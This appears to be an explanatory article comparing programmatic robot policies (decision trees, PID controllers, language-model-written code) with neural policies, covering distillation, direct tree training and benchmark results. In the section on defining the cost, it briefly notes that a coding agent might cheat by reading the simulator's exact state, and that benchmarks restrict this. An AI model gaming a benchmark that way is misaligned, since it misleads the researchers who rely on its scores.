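# The performance cost of restricting robot control to programs

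## What is a programmatic policy, and how is its cost measured?

In robotics, a policy is the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. A programmatic policy is written as a program, such as a decision tree, a list of rules, a state machine or a couple of thousand lines of Python. A neural policy uses a trained neural network, which often has millions or billions of weights that nobody can follow line by line. Engineers have run robots on programs since at least the 1970s, and learned policies now compete with those programs at walking, racing and handling objects. The cost of restricting a robot to programs is the performance it loses when its designers rule out neural policies.

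### Policies, returns and how to get them

Reinforcement learning supplies the usual vocabulary. At every time step the robot observes a state, the policy picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, in most formulations with later rewards weighted down a little. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, write the search for a good policy as

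$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}\right]$$

where π is a policy, R the reward at each step, γ a discount factor between 0 and 1, and Π the policy class, the set of policies that the method may choose from. Pick a network architecture, and Π contains every setting of its weights. Pick a small programming language, and Π contains every program that its grammar permits. Nothing else in the formula changes, so one can swap one Π for the other and see how far the maximum falls.

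Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) searches the neural version of Π by trial and error. The network acts, usually in simulation and over many episodes, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to favour behaviour that raised the return. A neural policy can also learn by imitation, where people steer the robot by remote control and the network learns to reproduce the recorded motions. Distillation replaces the human demonstrator with a trained neural policy, the teacher, and fits a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to the teacher's actions.

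Much current work on robot hands and arms uses vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build a VLA, developers take a network that already links images and text and fine-tune it to output robot motion. The model takes in camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and typically outputs a short sequence of future actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to Google's RT-2. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, and one of the best known, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of data from remote-controlled robots.

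Model predictive control (MPC), a method from control theory, requires no learning. At each control step, it uses a mathematical model of the robot to compute the best sequence of actions over a short horizon. It executes only the first action, then measures the new state and computes again. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) contrasts optimal control, which begins with models and objectives, with reinforcement learning (RL), which begins with interaction and experience. MPC does its heavy computing while the robot moves, whereas deep RL does it beforehand and produces a network that needs only one quick evaluation per step.

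Real robots run several layers of software at once. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose object detection runs at about 30 Hz, its trajectory planner at about 10 Hz and its flight controller at about 200 Hz. A programs-only rule could apply to one of these layers and not the others.

### From decision trees to code that calls a network

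The word "program" covers very different policy classes, and the price of the restriction depends on which of them a designer has in mind.

Small decision trees and rule lists are among the strictest forms of programmatic policy. Each branching point tests a condition on the robot's state, and each leaf specifies an action. *DiPRL* (2026) uses a typical recent version, with nested if/else branches, conditions that are linear functions of the state features, and a maximum depth at which only actions may appear.

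A little looser is a formula, or a few formulas with a rule for switching between them. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete policy for MountainCar, a toy problem in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. It computes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed and takes the action whose sum is largest. PID control gives richer formulas. A PID controller corrects an error in proportion to its present size (P), its accumulated past (I) and its rate of change (D). Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, defined a small language of PID controllers joined by if/else and searched it for programs that could drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Here is an acceleration policy in that language, which Rajabpour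 and colleagues reproduce, rewritten as ordinary code:

```python
if abs(track_position) < 0.001:      # car is on the centre line
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
error = target - rpm
acceleration = (3.97 * error
                + 0.01 * sum_of_recent_errors
                + 48.79 * (previous_rpm - rpm))
```

That is the whole rule. Verma and colleagues offered their programs 29 sensors, and this one uses two of them.

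A state machine adds a memory of what the robot is currently doing. Rajabpour and colleagues describe one for leaving a tight parking space. The car drives forward and left until it is too close to the car ahead, then backs up to the right, and repeats this until it is clear and can straighten out. The action depends on the current mode as well as the sensor readings, whereas a plain decision tree always gives the same action for the same readings.

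Model-based controllers such as MPC are programs in a slightly unusual sense. People can read the model, the objective and the constraints, but no line of code states what the robot will do in a given situation, because a numerical optimiser computes the action while the robot is running.

General-purpose Python is much less restrictive. A program can loop, store variables, retry after a failure and call primitives, which are ready-made functions for tasks such as locating an object or moving the gripper to a pose. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for language models that program robots. In its easiest setting, the primitives use the simulator's exact record of where everything is.

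A real robot has no such record, so the next class of programs calls a perception network. In the harder settings of Fu and colleagues, a network called SAM 3 finds the object described by a phrase such as "red cube", and another network proposes ways to grasp it. The frozen programs in *PyRUA-Dex* (Ruan, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also call SAM 3. Each was developed by a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps. "Frozen" means that the finished program runs on the robot without calling a language model. One of these programs, for a task with a hammer and two screwdrivers, has 2,241 lines in 22 files, which makes it hard to describe as a policy that somebody can simply read.

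At the loose end, code calls a learned policy. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Robotics*, give this miniature (the comments are added):

```python
xyz = find_3d("red cube")      # detection network plus depth data
move_to(xyz)                   # planned arm motion
vla("grasp cube")              # a VLA performs the grasp
if not holding(): ask_vlm()    # on failure, query a vision-language model
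```

This is a hybrid policy, in which code makes some decisions and a learned policy makes others. Whether to call it a program is partly a matter of taste. But a network handles the grasp, which is probably the hardest part, and that is what matters when asking how much performance is lost by restricting control to programs.

### Why people want programs

A person can read a program and work out in advance what the robot will do. Engineers can test its functions one at a time, and a verification tool can try to prove that a dangerous action never occurs on any input. When something goes wrong, a programmer can repair the faulty part without retraining the rest. Verma and colleagues cited easier reading and symbolic verification as their reasons for using programs in 2018, and Ruan and colleagues still describe programmatic policies in much the same terms. The interpretability tax is the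 performance that people give up to get a policy they can read and check. It equals the performance lost by using programs only if the programs are readable, and researchers have no agreed measure of readability. Kohler and colleagues use two stand-ins, the time it takes to compute one action and the size of the policy when written out in full, partly because a very deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact network.

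### Defining the cost

The cost of using programs is N − P, where N is the performance of the best neural policy anyone has found for a task, and P is the performance of the best program found with the same sensors and budget.

The condition on sensors keeps the comparison fair, because a program that gets exact object positions from a simulator has an advantage over a network that works from pixels. A coding agent with access to a computer might cheat in this way, whereas a learned policy can't because its inputs are fixed. So *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, has a standard setting that provides the kind of observations a learned policy receives. Ruan and colleagues also limit their finished programs to the cameras, joint positions and fingertip touch that the benchmark offers to trained policies.

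Budgets are harder to equalise. Ruan and colleagues compared their programs with policies trained on about 1,300 human demonstrations. The programs used no demonstrations but consumed hundreds of millions of language-model tokens per task. Nobody has a way to convert demonstrations into tokens, so comparisons like this one meet the budget condition only loosely.

The definitions use the word "found" because N and P reflect what people have achieved so far. A better training method or coding agent can change either number within months, so a cost is hard to interpret without a date.

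### Three sources of loss

A program can fall short for different reasons, and the remedies differ. Imagine two programs that nobody has written. Let P_ideal be the score of the best program in the allowed class if every sensing and motion function it called worked perfectly, and P_real the score of the best program in that class with the functions that actually exist. Then

$$N - P = (N - P_{\text{ideal}}) + (P_{\text{real}} - P) + (P_{\text{ideal}} - P_{\text{real}})$$

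The terms on the right are, in order, the representation gap, the search gap and the interface gap.

- The representation gap is performance lost because no policy in the allowed class can do as well. A decision tree with eight leaves and a fixed steering angle at each can only ever steer at eight angles, however well someone chooses them.
- The search gap is performance lost because a good program exists and the method failed to find it. Verma and colleagues reported that a neural policy to guide the search was key to finding a TORCS program that could complete a lap.
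- The interface gap is performance lost in the functions that a program calls. In a comparison on a mobile robot in *MobiAgent* (2026), programs built with CaP-X drove to the target reliably and then tended to fail at the grasp.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) notes that any evaluation of robot code depends on the information and control functions the interface provides.

Nobody can measure P_ideal or P_real directly, but experiments can estimate them by substitution. Fu and colleagues ran the same high-level functions with the simulator's exact state and then with camera-based perception, so the difference in success estimates the perception part of the interface gap. They also wrote programs by hand using the same functions the language models had. If a human's program scores higher than the model's, the search gap is at least the difference between their scores.

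It can be hard to tell an interface gap from a search gap. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to find a radio and pick it up. The human-written program brought the robot within a metre of the radio in 88% of 25 trials but completed the task in only 36%, often because the robot had driven so close that it lost sight of the radio. Their coding agent raised the completion rate to 56% by moving the robot back to a better view, so a fair share of the loss was a search gap, even though it looked like an interface gap. The difference between the two programs amounts to five successes.

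Restricting the policy class further tends to widen the representation gap and narrow the search gap, since fewer programs are left to search. Lai and colleagues saw something like this when they made language models fill in fixed templates, such as behaviour trees, instead of writing free-form Python. The templates helped Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weakest of the three models at programming, but they hurt Claude Sonnet 5.5, and they limited Claude Opus 5.5 when the tasks changed.

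### When the cost is negative, and when measures disagree

N − P can be negative. The search gap cannot be, because P_real is by definition at least as good as any program found, and the interface gap should not be, because perfect functions should not make the best program worse. So when a program wins, the representation gap must be negative, which means the class contains a program better than any neural policy people have trained. A network could probably represent the winning behaviour too, but training did not find it, so neural policies also have a search gap.

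The sign can also depend on what one measures. Verma and colleagues' 2018 experiments are a good case. On the Aalborg track, where both kinds of policy had trained, the neural policy averaged 1:49 a lap and the program 2:38, a cost of 49 seconds. On two tracks that neither had trained on, the program finished and all three neural policies crashed. (Rajabpour and colleagues later found that a more cautious reward was enough to get neural policies round those tracks too.)

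Success and speed also gave different rankings in November 2026, when the frozen programs of Ruan and colleagues narrowly beat the best trained policy on a dexterous-hand benchmark, averaging 60.6% success against 58.6%, but used more steps. Trained policies still did better on 11 of the 26 tasks, including some of the most contact-rich manipulation, where success depends on controlling force and slip during touch.

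Changing the test conditions can reverse a ranking of policies. Lai and colleagues note that π0.5, a successor of π0, succeeds more than 95% of the time on the standard version of LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, but about a quarter of the time after someone moves the objects. The ranking also depends on which condition changes. When Fu and colleagues swapped the objects' positions, π0.5 beat their coding agent on two of three groups of tasks. When they changed the instruction so that the robot had to handle a different object, π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time and the agent between 14% and 18%. That agent queried language models during every attempt, so the comparison is weaker evidence about frozen programs.

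Papers report development effort less consistently than any other measure. For Ruan and colleagues, finding a working program took a median of 427 million tokens and 21.6 hours of agent time per task. Making it reliable took a median of another 214 million tokens and 14.8 hours on the tasks with recorded counts. Running the program after that uses no tokens. A policy trained on demonstrations needs people to collect them first, and Ruan and colleagues say they must be collected again for a new robot hand.

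## How much return is lost when a neural policy is turned into a tree or rule list?

Distillation experiments measure the lost return fairly directly, because the teacher and the tree usually act in the same simulator and are scored by the same reward function. Most of the experiments use classic control tasks, MuJoCo tasks or Atari games. Classic control tasks are small physics problems such as CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. The MuJoCo tasks, named after a physics simulator, include simple robots such as HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner with 17 numbers in its state and six joints to drive. On classic control, a good tree loses little or nothing. On the harder MuJoCo robots, trees with a thousand leaves have lost about half of the teacher's return.

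### From behaviour cloning to VIPER

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. The teacher controls the robot for many episodes, the software records each state and the teacher's action, and a learning algorithm fits a tree to the recordings. The usual algorithm, CART, splits the data using the test on a single sensor value that best separates the actions, then repeats this on each part.

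Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why small imitation errors can cause large losses. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits, and an episode lasts T steps with a cost of at most 1 per step. The student's extra cost can then reach T²ε, because one early mistake may take the robot to states the teacher never visited, where the student has no training data. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 1,000, which equals the cost of failing at every step.

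Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Let the teacher control the robot, and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a student to the recordings.
3. Let the student control the robot. Record the states it reaches, each with the action that the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add these to all the earlier recordings, fit a new student to the whole set, and return to step 3.

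After a fixed number of rounds, the method keeps the student that does best in validation. The guarantee on lost return improves to roughly uTε, where ε is now measured on states the students visit and u is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. u is small if the teacher can recover within a few steps, but if a single mistake ends the episode, as in CartPole, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

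Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with those costly mistakes. Their algorithm, VIPER, runs the DAgger loop but resamples the recordings before each fit, so that a state s turns up in proportion to the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

V(s) is the return the teacher collects from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the return if the robot first takes action a and the teacher then carries on. The weight is V(s) minus the smallest Q(s, a), which is the return lost by taking the worst action in s. Take a CartPole episode with 400 steps to go and one point per step. While the pole is upright, the teacher can recover from a push in either direction, so V and the smallest Q are both 400 and the weight is zero. If the pole is about to fall, and the right push would save it but the wrong one would end the episode after two more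 steps, the smallest Q is 2 and the weight is 398. The tree learner therefore uses its splits on the second kind of state.

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a problem that shows why counting a policy's disagreements with its teacher is a poor way to judge its return. In this problem, a policy that disagrees with the teacher in only one state gets no return, while one that disagrees almost everywhere gets nearly the maximum.

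In their tests on Pong, the weighting cut the tree needed for a perfect score of 21 from 7,967 nodes to 769. The tree's inputs were seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, whereas its teacher used screen images. It also matters whether the training data includes states the student reaches itself. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) ran VIPER on Pong with the teacher collecting all the data, and the score fell from 21.0 to −7.6. They recovered most of the lost score without any student data by scoring every action on its long-term value, whereas VIPER only separates the teacher's action from the rest.

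### How the loss varies by task

The weighting needs a teacher that can estimate the value of each action in a short list. Kohler and colleagues could not use it with their MuJoCo teachers, whose joint torques vary continuously, so they used plain DAgger on the tasks where trees perform worst. Their 2025 comparison is the largest of its kind, with about 40,000 distilled policies, including 35,000 for classic control, 5,000 for MuJoCo and 400 for Atari. The students were decision trees of 4 to 128 nodes, oblique trees (whose tests combine several sensor values), linear formulas and tiny neural networks.

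On classic control the students almost always matched their teachers. On MuJoCo and Atari they fell short on average, even with the best imitation method for each family of tasks. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both classic control and MuJoCo. No class of student was best everywhere, but the tiny networks tended to do best on classic control and the trees on Atari, where the students received the positions of objects instead of pixels. The averages pool all the classes, so the MuJoCo shortfall can't be attributed to trees alone, and it partly reflects how small the students were. Some compact policies reached a return of 3,000 on HalfCheetah, which Kohler and colleagues count as solving it, but good teachers score far above that.

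Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed much bigger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves. These are their average returns before pruning:

| Task | Numbers in the state | Teacher | Tree | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 | 44% lost |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 | 54% lost |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 | none |
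| LunarLander, continuous thrust | 8 | 262 | 236 | 10% lost |
| LunarLander, four actions | 8 | 149 | 233 | tree 84 points higher |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 488 | 2% lost |
| Pendulum | 3 | −174 | −207 | 33 points lost |

The LunarLander tree beat a weak teacher, a network whose return of 149 fell short of the 200 that counts as solving the task. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that trees land better than good networks. They think the cap on leaves probably caused the large losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

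An older result fits that explanation. In 2018 Bastani and colleagues distilled a HalfCheetah teacher into a tree of 9,757 nodes, nearly five times the size of a 1,024-leaf tree. The tree scored 4,014 against the teacher's 4,189, a loss of 4%. But their teacher was much weaker than the 2026 one. If the two versions of the task are comparable, the 2026 tree scored higher than the 2018 teacher despite losing 44% of its own teacher's return. The percentage lost therefore depends a good deal on how good the network is, and it can grow as training methods improve, even if trees improve too.

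Ringer and Tokic then pruned their trees. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, removes the least-used nodes and keeps the change only if the return holds up. On LunarLander with continuous thrust, the return fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. The 32-leaf tree therefore kept most of the return, though returns varied so much between episodes that the fall and rise may be partly noise.

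The size of a tree or rule list matters because people have to read it. In *Conservative Q-Improvement*, Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) recall that chess experts in the 1980s struggled to follow a program that explained itself through a very complex decision tree. A HalfCheetah tree with 1,024 leaves loses 44% of the neural policy's return and is still far too big for anyone to take in.

### Training the tree without a teacher

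A designer can also train a tree directly on reward, without a neural teacher. Roth and colleagues did this with a method that added a split only when the expected gain in return was large enough, and they tested it on a simple two-dimensional navigation task.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) introduced DTPO, an algorithm that starts from a single leaf that chooses every action with equal probability. In each of 1,500 rounds, DTPO runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimates which actions did better than expected. It then shifts the action probabilities towards those actions and fits a new tree to the shifted values.

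*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which adjusts the tests in a single tree by gradient descent, much as deep RL adjusts weights. Because a yes-or-no test has no slope for gradient descent to follow, SYMPOL uses the yes-or-no answer when the tree acts and a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.

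| Study | Task | Best network | Tree trained directly | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vos and Verwer | CartPole | 493 | 494 | 367 |
| Vos and Verwer | CartPole, pole starts hanging down | 599 | 414 | 444 |
| Vos and Verwer | Pendulum, two torques only | −149 | −628 | −207 |
| Marton and colleagues | CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Marton and colleagues | LunarLander, four actions | 241 | −57 | −150 |
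| Marton and colleagues | Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |

Direct training reduces the loss on some tasks and increases it on others. DTPO beat VIPER on CartPole largely because VIPER's teacher averaged only 306. With 16 leaves each, DTPO did far worse than distillation on Pendulum, but with 128 leaves the two methods performed about equally well overall. SYMPOL clearly beat the distilled trees on LunarLander and Pendulum, using small trees that averaged about 50 nodes. But its score of −57 on LunarLander is far too low to count as solving the task, and Marton and colleagues themselves say that SYMPOL may not suit environments that model physical relationships. Neither set of control tests includes a MuJoCo robot, so they don't show whether direct training would reduce the loss on HalfCheetah.

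The LunarLander figures and the pruning results together suggest that small trees fail on LunarLander mostly because the training methods don't find the good ones. Ringer and Tokic's pruned trees with 29 to 33 leaves averaged between 168 and 206, well above SYMPOL's −57 at a broadly similar size. Their version of the lander has continuous thrust, so the comparison is loose. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Vos and Verwer likewise found that VIPER's trees fall short of the best trade-off between size and return on small problems where an exact search is possible.

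### Why trees fit continuous motion badly

Giving each leaf one fixed action does not handicap a tree when the task offers only a few actions. CartPole allows only a push left or right, so every deterministic policy for it, including a neural one, divides the states into regions of constant action, and the tree only has to put the borders in the right places. In HalfCheetah, however, a policy sets six torques that can vary smoothly with the state, and a tree with fixed actions can only approximate this variation in steps.

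A short calculation gives the number of steps in the staircase. Scale every sensor reading to run from 0 to 1, and let f be the ideal torque at one joint. Suppose that f has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the maximum norm, which means that

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le \max_i |x_i - y_i|$$

The torque never changes by more than the largest change in any reading. If we divide the space of readings into boxes with sides of 0.1 and give each box the torque at its centre, no reading in a box is more than 0.05 from its value at the centre, so the torque is never wrong by more than 0.05. This requires 10 boxes for one reading, 100 for two, and 10¹⁷ for the 17 readings of HalfCheetah.

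Better-chosen boxes would help with some functions, but not all. Suppose the ideal torque is the average of the 17 readings. Across any box, this torque varies by the average length of the box's sides, so that average can be at most 0.1. Such a box has a volume of at most 0.1¹⁷, so filling the space takes at least 10¹⁷ boxes. A linear formula computes the same torque exactly with 17 weights.

Constant leaves cause the problem in this example, and a program that can contain formulas avoids it. Kohler and colleagues point to earlier work in which purely linear policies solved MuJoCo tasks. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes the features and an optimiser fits the matrix that turns them into continuous actions for MuJoCo robots.

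Trees that test one reading at a time also need many splits to approximate a diagonal boundary. When balancing a pole, for example, the right push depends on both the pole's angle and its angular speed, so the boundary between "push left" and "push right" is diagonal when the two readings are plotted against each other. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) gave the tree an extra input, the angle plus a multiple of the angular speed, so that a single test could split diagonally.

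Real policies need far fewer boxes than the worst case. Cutting each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings just once, in every combination, would produce 2¹⁷ = 131,072 boxes, but Ringer and Tokic's tree reached a return of 5,023 with at most 1,024 boxes.

One reason is that a robot visits very little of its state space. A steady gait repeats itself, so its states lie close to a loop. If the loop has a length of 5 in the scaled units, about 50 boxes with sides of 0.1 can cover it, regardless of how many dimensions the state space has. Pushes and stumbles move the robot off the loop, so covering those states takes more boxes. Vos and Verwer trained DTPO only on the states that its current tree reaches, because a small tree has no capacity to spare for the others.

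Neighbouring states also often call for the same action. *dtControl* (2020), a tool that converts controllers into trees, reduced a cart-pole controller from 271 state symbols in a lookup table to 6.

Many errors also have little effect on return. In states where VIPER's weight is close to zero, a wrong torque barely lowers the return, so a tree can be crude there. Bastani and colleagues needed only three nodes (one test and two leaves) for a perfect score on their version of CartPole.

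### Chattering

A tree's output can also jump at a split, which can cause chattering, where the controller switches rapidly between two actions. Suppose the leaf on one side of a split pushes a pole to the left and the leaf on the other side pushes it to the right. If each push carries the state back across the split, the controller reverses its action at every time step. At 200 Hz, it could reverse a motor up to 200 times a second.

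In a master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour distilled a network into a tree of depth 7 on MuJoCo's inverted pendulum. Both policies kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, but the network held it almost still with small corrections, while the tree rocked it between two angles with rapidly alternating force. They warn that such a signal could cause severe wear in real hardware. They plot the force without giving a switching rate, and their figure for the swing, about 0.5 radians either way, can't be right because the episode ends at 0.209.

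The return doesn't reflect any of this, because the task gives one point for every step the pole stays up. Even the return on tasks that penalize effort may miss part of it. Walker2d's reward, for example, subtracts a penalty for large actions but has no separate penalty for switching between them.

Chattering can also make a policy fail. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that plays a simplified Pong into a 31-node tree, which averaged a perfect score of 250 over 50 games. An automated solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. Adding one node at the top repaired the tree, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the new version never loses.

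The usual way to prevent rapid switching between controllers is hysteresis, which makes it harder to switch back. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) studies a robot that alternates between a learned controller and a cautious one. The learned controller takes over again only after the risk has stayed acceptable for T seconds, and the paper's proof that the robot reaches its goal still holds. Counting those seconds requires memory, which makes the overall design closer to a state machine than a plain tree.

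Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest passing the tree's output through a filter that smooths fast changes. Another option is to put a linear formula in each leaf, so that the action varies smoothly within the leaf. Bastani and colleagues trained a three-node tree of this kind to control a cart-pole, this time using a model-based controller as the teacher. The tree got a perfect score, and they proved that, under a close approximation of the physics, it brings the pole back to rest after small disturbances.

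## Is the loss due to programs themselves or to the search for them?

On simulated control tasks, much of the loss comes from the search. Since 2025, programs written by language models have matched or beaten deep RL on many of these tasks. Better search methods have also repeatedly found better programs within classes of programs where earlier methods did badly. The highest scores on MuJoCo robots are harder to interpret, because the programs that achieved them also plan ahead with a copy of the simulator.

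### Why good programs are hard to find

A network's behaviour changes gradually with its weights, so deep RL can estimate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to all the weights would raise the return, and adjust the weights in that direction. Programs rarely allow this, because an if-statement can't be changed gradually into a loop, and a slight change to a threshold leaves most actions unchanged and reverses a few. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, note that gradients are hard to compute for programs and that some classes of program have none.

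Trying every program is also impractical. LunarLander has eight sensor readings and four actions. If each test in a decision tree can use any reading and any of ten thresholds, there are 80⁷ × 4⁸, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, small trees with seven tests and eight leaves. A computer that scored a million of them per second would need more than 40,000 years to score them all.

Imitating a neural teacher makes the search for a program easier, because the teacher supplies an action for every state. But imitation can fail when the teacher does something that no program in the class can express. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by crossing a narrow plank or by taking a long detour. The teacher crosses the plank with constant fine corrections. Programs that can steer at only three fixed angles can't make those corrections, so under the program that copies the teacher most closely, the robot goes onto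 the plank and falls off. Another program in the class could take the detour and get the robot there safely, but the imitation algorithm doesn't choose it because its actions differ from the teacher's from the first step.

In 2018, Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for racing programs with NDPS, a method that imitates a neural teacher. A year later, Verma and colleagues acknowledged that such imitation can leave a large performance gap and that direct search often fails to reach even a basic level. Their new method, PROPEL, adds a neural correction to the current program, improves the correction by gradient steps, fits a new program to the result and repeats. It beat NDPS on all five racing tracks while using a similar programming language.

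Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, trained programs without a teacher. They replaced each if-statement with a smooth blend of its two branches, so that gradients could adjust the program's structure as well as its numbers. In one test, a four-legged robot had to walk through a maze to a target. The neural teacher finished with 11% of the starting distance left, a program that imitated it with 33%, and their directly trained program with 10%. All these policies could use ready-made neural skills such as "walk left", or imitated a teacher that did. When Qiu and Zhu kept their search method but allowed only linear formulas in place of the skills, 87% of the distance remained, so the building blocks mattered even more than the search in that maze.

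### Language models as program searchers

A language model has been trained on a lot of control code, so it can make large changes to a program and still produce one that makes sense. In a typical search, the model writes a controller and a simulator scores it. The model then receives the code, the score and often a description of what went wrong, and writes a revision. Evolutionary versions keep a pool of programs and use the model to alter or combine the best ones.

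*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o in an evolutionary search for a program to control LunarLander. The search used about 200 calls to the model and a million simulation steps, and produced a 59-line program with an average return of 143.6. PPO, a standard deep RL algorithm, reached 214 with the same number of steps. The program scored above 200, which counts as a successful landing, in 70% of episodes, and PPO did so in 60%. If each rate comes from ten episodes, as the scores during the search did, the program made one more successful landing than PPO.

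The simplified version of the program that Guo and colleagues print is in effect a decision tree. Its conditions compare single readings with thresholds, and every branch returns a fixed action:

```python
if y > 0.6:                          # high above the pad
    if vy < -1.0: return 2           # falling fast: main engine
    if angle > 0.05 or w > 0.1: return 3    # tilting: side engine
```

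SYMPOL, which trains small trees directly on reward, averaged −57 on the four-action lander. Although the two versions of the task may differ and the full program handles some extra cases, a large part of SYMPOL's loss seems to have come from its search. Trees can score higher still, since Ringer and Tokic's much bigger tree averaged 233.

In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the language model that searches for programs also sees pictures of how each one flew or drove. The search and PPO used the same number of simulated episodes. On Car Racing tracks that neither had trained on, the programs completed 96.4% of the track on average and PPO 94.5%. On new Lunar Lander starts, PPO scored slightly higher, 0.846 to 0.819, on a measure that combines return, fuel and safe landings. The comparison somewhat favoured the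 programs, because their search optimised these test scores directly, while PPO trained on the games' default rewards, which in Car Racing include a penalty for every frame that passes.

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) makes a more tightly controlled comparison, but on fluids instead of robots. It covers 13 simulated tasks, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets. The main coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, had the same observations, rewards and number of simulation steps as deep RL. It could not use neural networks, read hidden simulator data or copy the simulator to look ahead. Its programs beat the best of three deep RL algorithms on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel, its program cut drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network.

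Some of the winning programs are very short. One task is to flatten waves in a thin falling film of liquid with five jets. The command for jet number *j* at step *t* is, with rounded numbers and without a step that sets small commands to zero,

$$\tilde a_t = \text{clip}\left(-0.348 \cdot 0.95^{\,j}\, \sigma_{t-11} + 0.026,\; -1,\; 1\right), \qquad a_t = 0.16\,\tilde a_t + 0.84\,a_{t-1}$$

σ summarises the shape of the wave just upstream of the jet, using its average, slope and curvature. The program uses the value of σ from 11 steps earlier, roughly the time the wave takes to reach the jet. "Clip" keeps the command between −1 and 1. The second formula mixes in 84% of the previous command, so the jet can't chatter the way a tree's output can.

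This program stores past observations, whereas a standard PPO network has no memory of its own, so the programs may have had an advantage even with identical sensors. The networks also had limited training, and some might have matched the programs with more simulation.

### Changing only the search

When two searches are run over the same class of programs, the search gap of the worse one is at least the difference in performance between the programs they find. Several studies make this comparison.

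*Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) uses Karel, a small language for steering a robot around a grid. An earlier system, LEAPS, turned programs into points in a learned numerical space and searched that space. Carvalho and colleagues instead searched by editing the code directly. Their hill-climbing method tries 250 variants of the current program, each with a random piece replaced by randomly generated code, and moves to the best one if it improves the return. On one two-stage task, they confirmed that the numerical space contained better programs than the searches in it had found.

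In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), the controller must roll a hot steel slab down to a target thickness. At each pass, it chooses how far to press the slab, how fast to roll it and how long to wait. The researchers ran a language-model search 52 times, changing some settings along the way.

The table adds comparisons from the studies by Guo, Hu, Garnier and their colleagues. Higher scores are better, but each row has its own scale.

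| Study | Task | What changed in the search | Worse search | Better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and colleagues | Karel, Snake | LEAPS to hill climbing on code | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Guo and colleagues | LunarLander | More feedback about failures, about 45 model calls each | 6.2 | 66.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Car Racing, new tracks | Pictures of the driving added | 79.3 | 96.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Lunar Lander, no starting program | GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini | 0.667 | 1.013 |
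| Garnier and colleagues | Seven flow tasks | Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Siboni and colleagues | Steel rolling | Median run to best of 52 | 30.4 | 55.5 |

In the flow-control row, a score of 1 appears to mark the best deep RL result. If so, programs found using Gemini achieved about half of what deep RL can, while those found using GPT-5.5 did better than deep RL on the same tasks and under the same rules. A researcher who used only one of these models would have reached a different conclusion about programs depending on which one they chose.

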